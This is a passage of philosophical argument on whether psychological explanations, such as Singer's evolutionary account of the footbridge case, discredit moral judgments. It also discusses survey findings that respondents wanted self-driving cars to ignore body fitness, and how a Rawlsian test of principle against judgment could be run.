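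Even in the first case, psychology discredits the judgments only when combined with the moral premise that body size is irrelevant to fault. The philosopher Peter Singer's criticism of the footbridge judgment has the same structure. He argues that people object to pushing the man because evolution gave them strong emotional responses to violence at close range, then adds the premise that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. Someone could accept the evolutionary explanation and still think that pushing is wrong because it uses the man as a means.

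Most of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted self-driving cars to ignore fitness when given that option. Many people therefore seem to endorse a principle that choices based on body size violate, and Rawls's last test concerns this kind of conflict. Researchers could run the test by showing participants the pattern in their own answers and asking whether they would rather change the answers or give up the principle.
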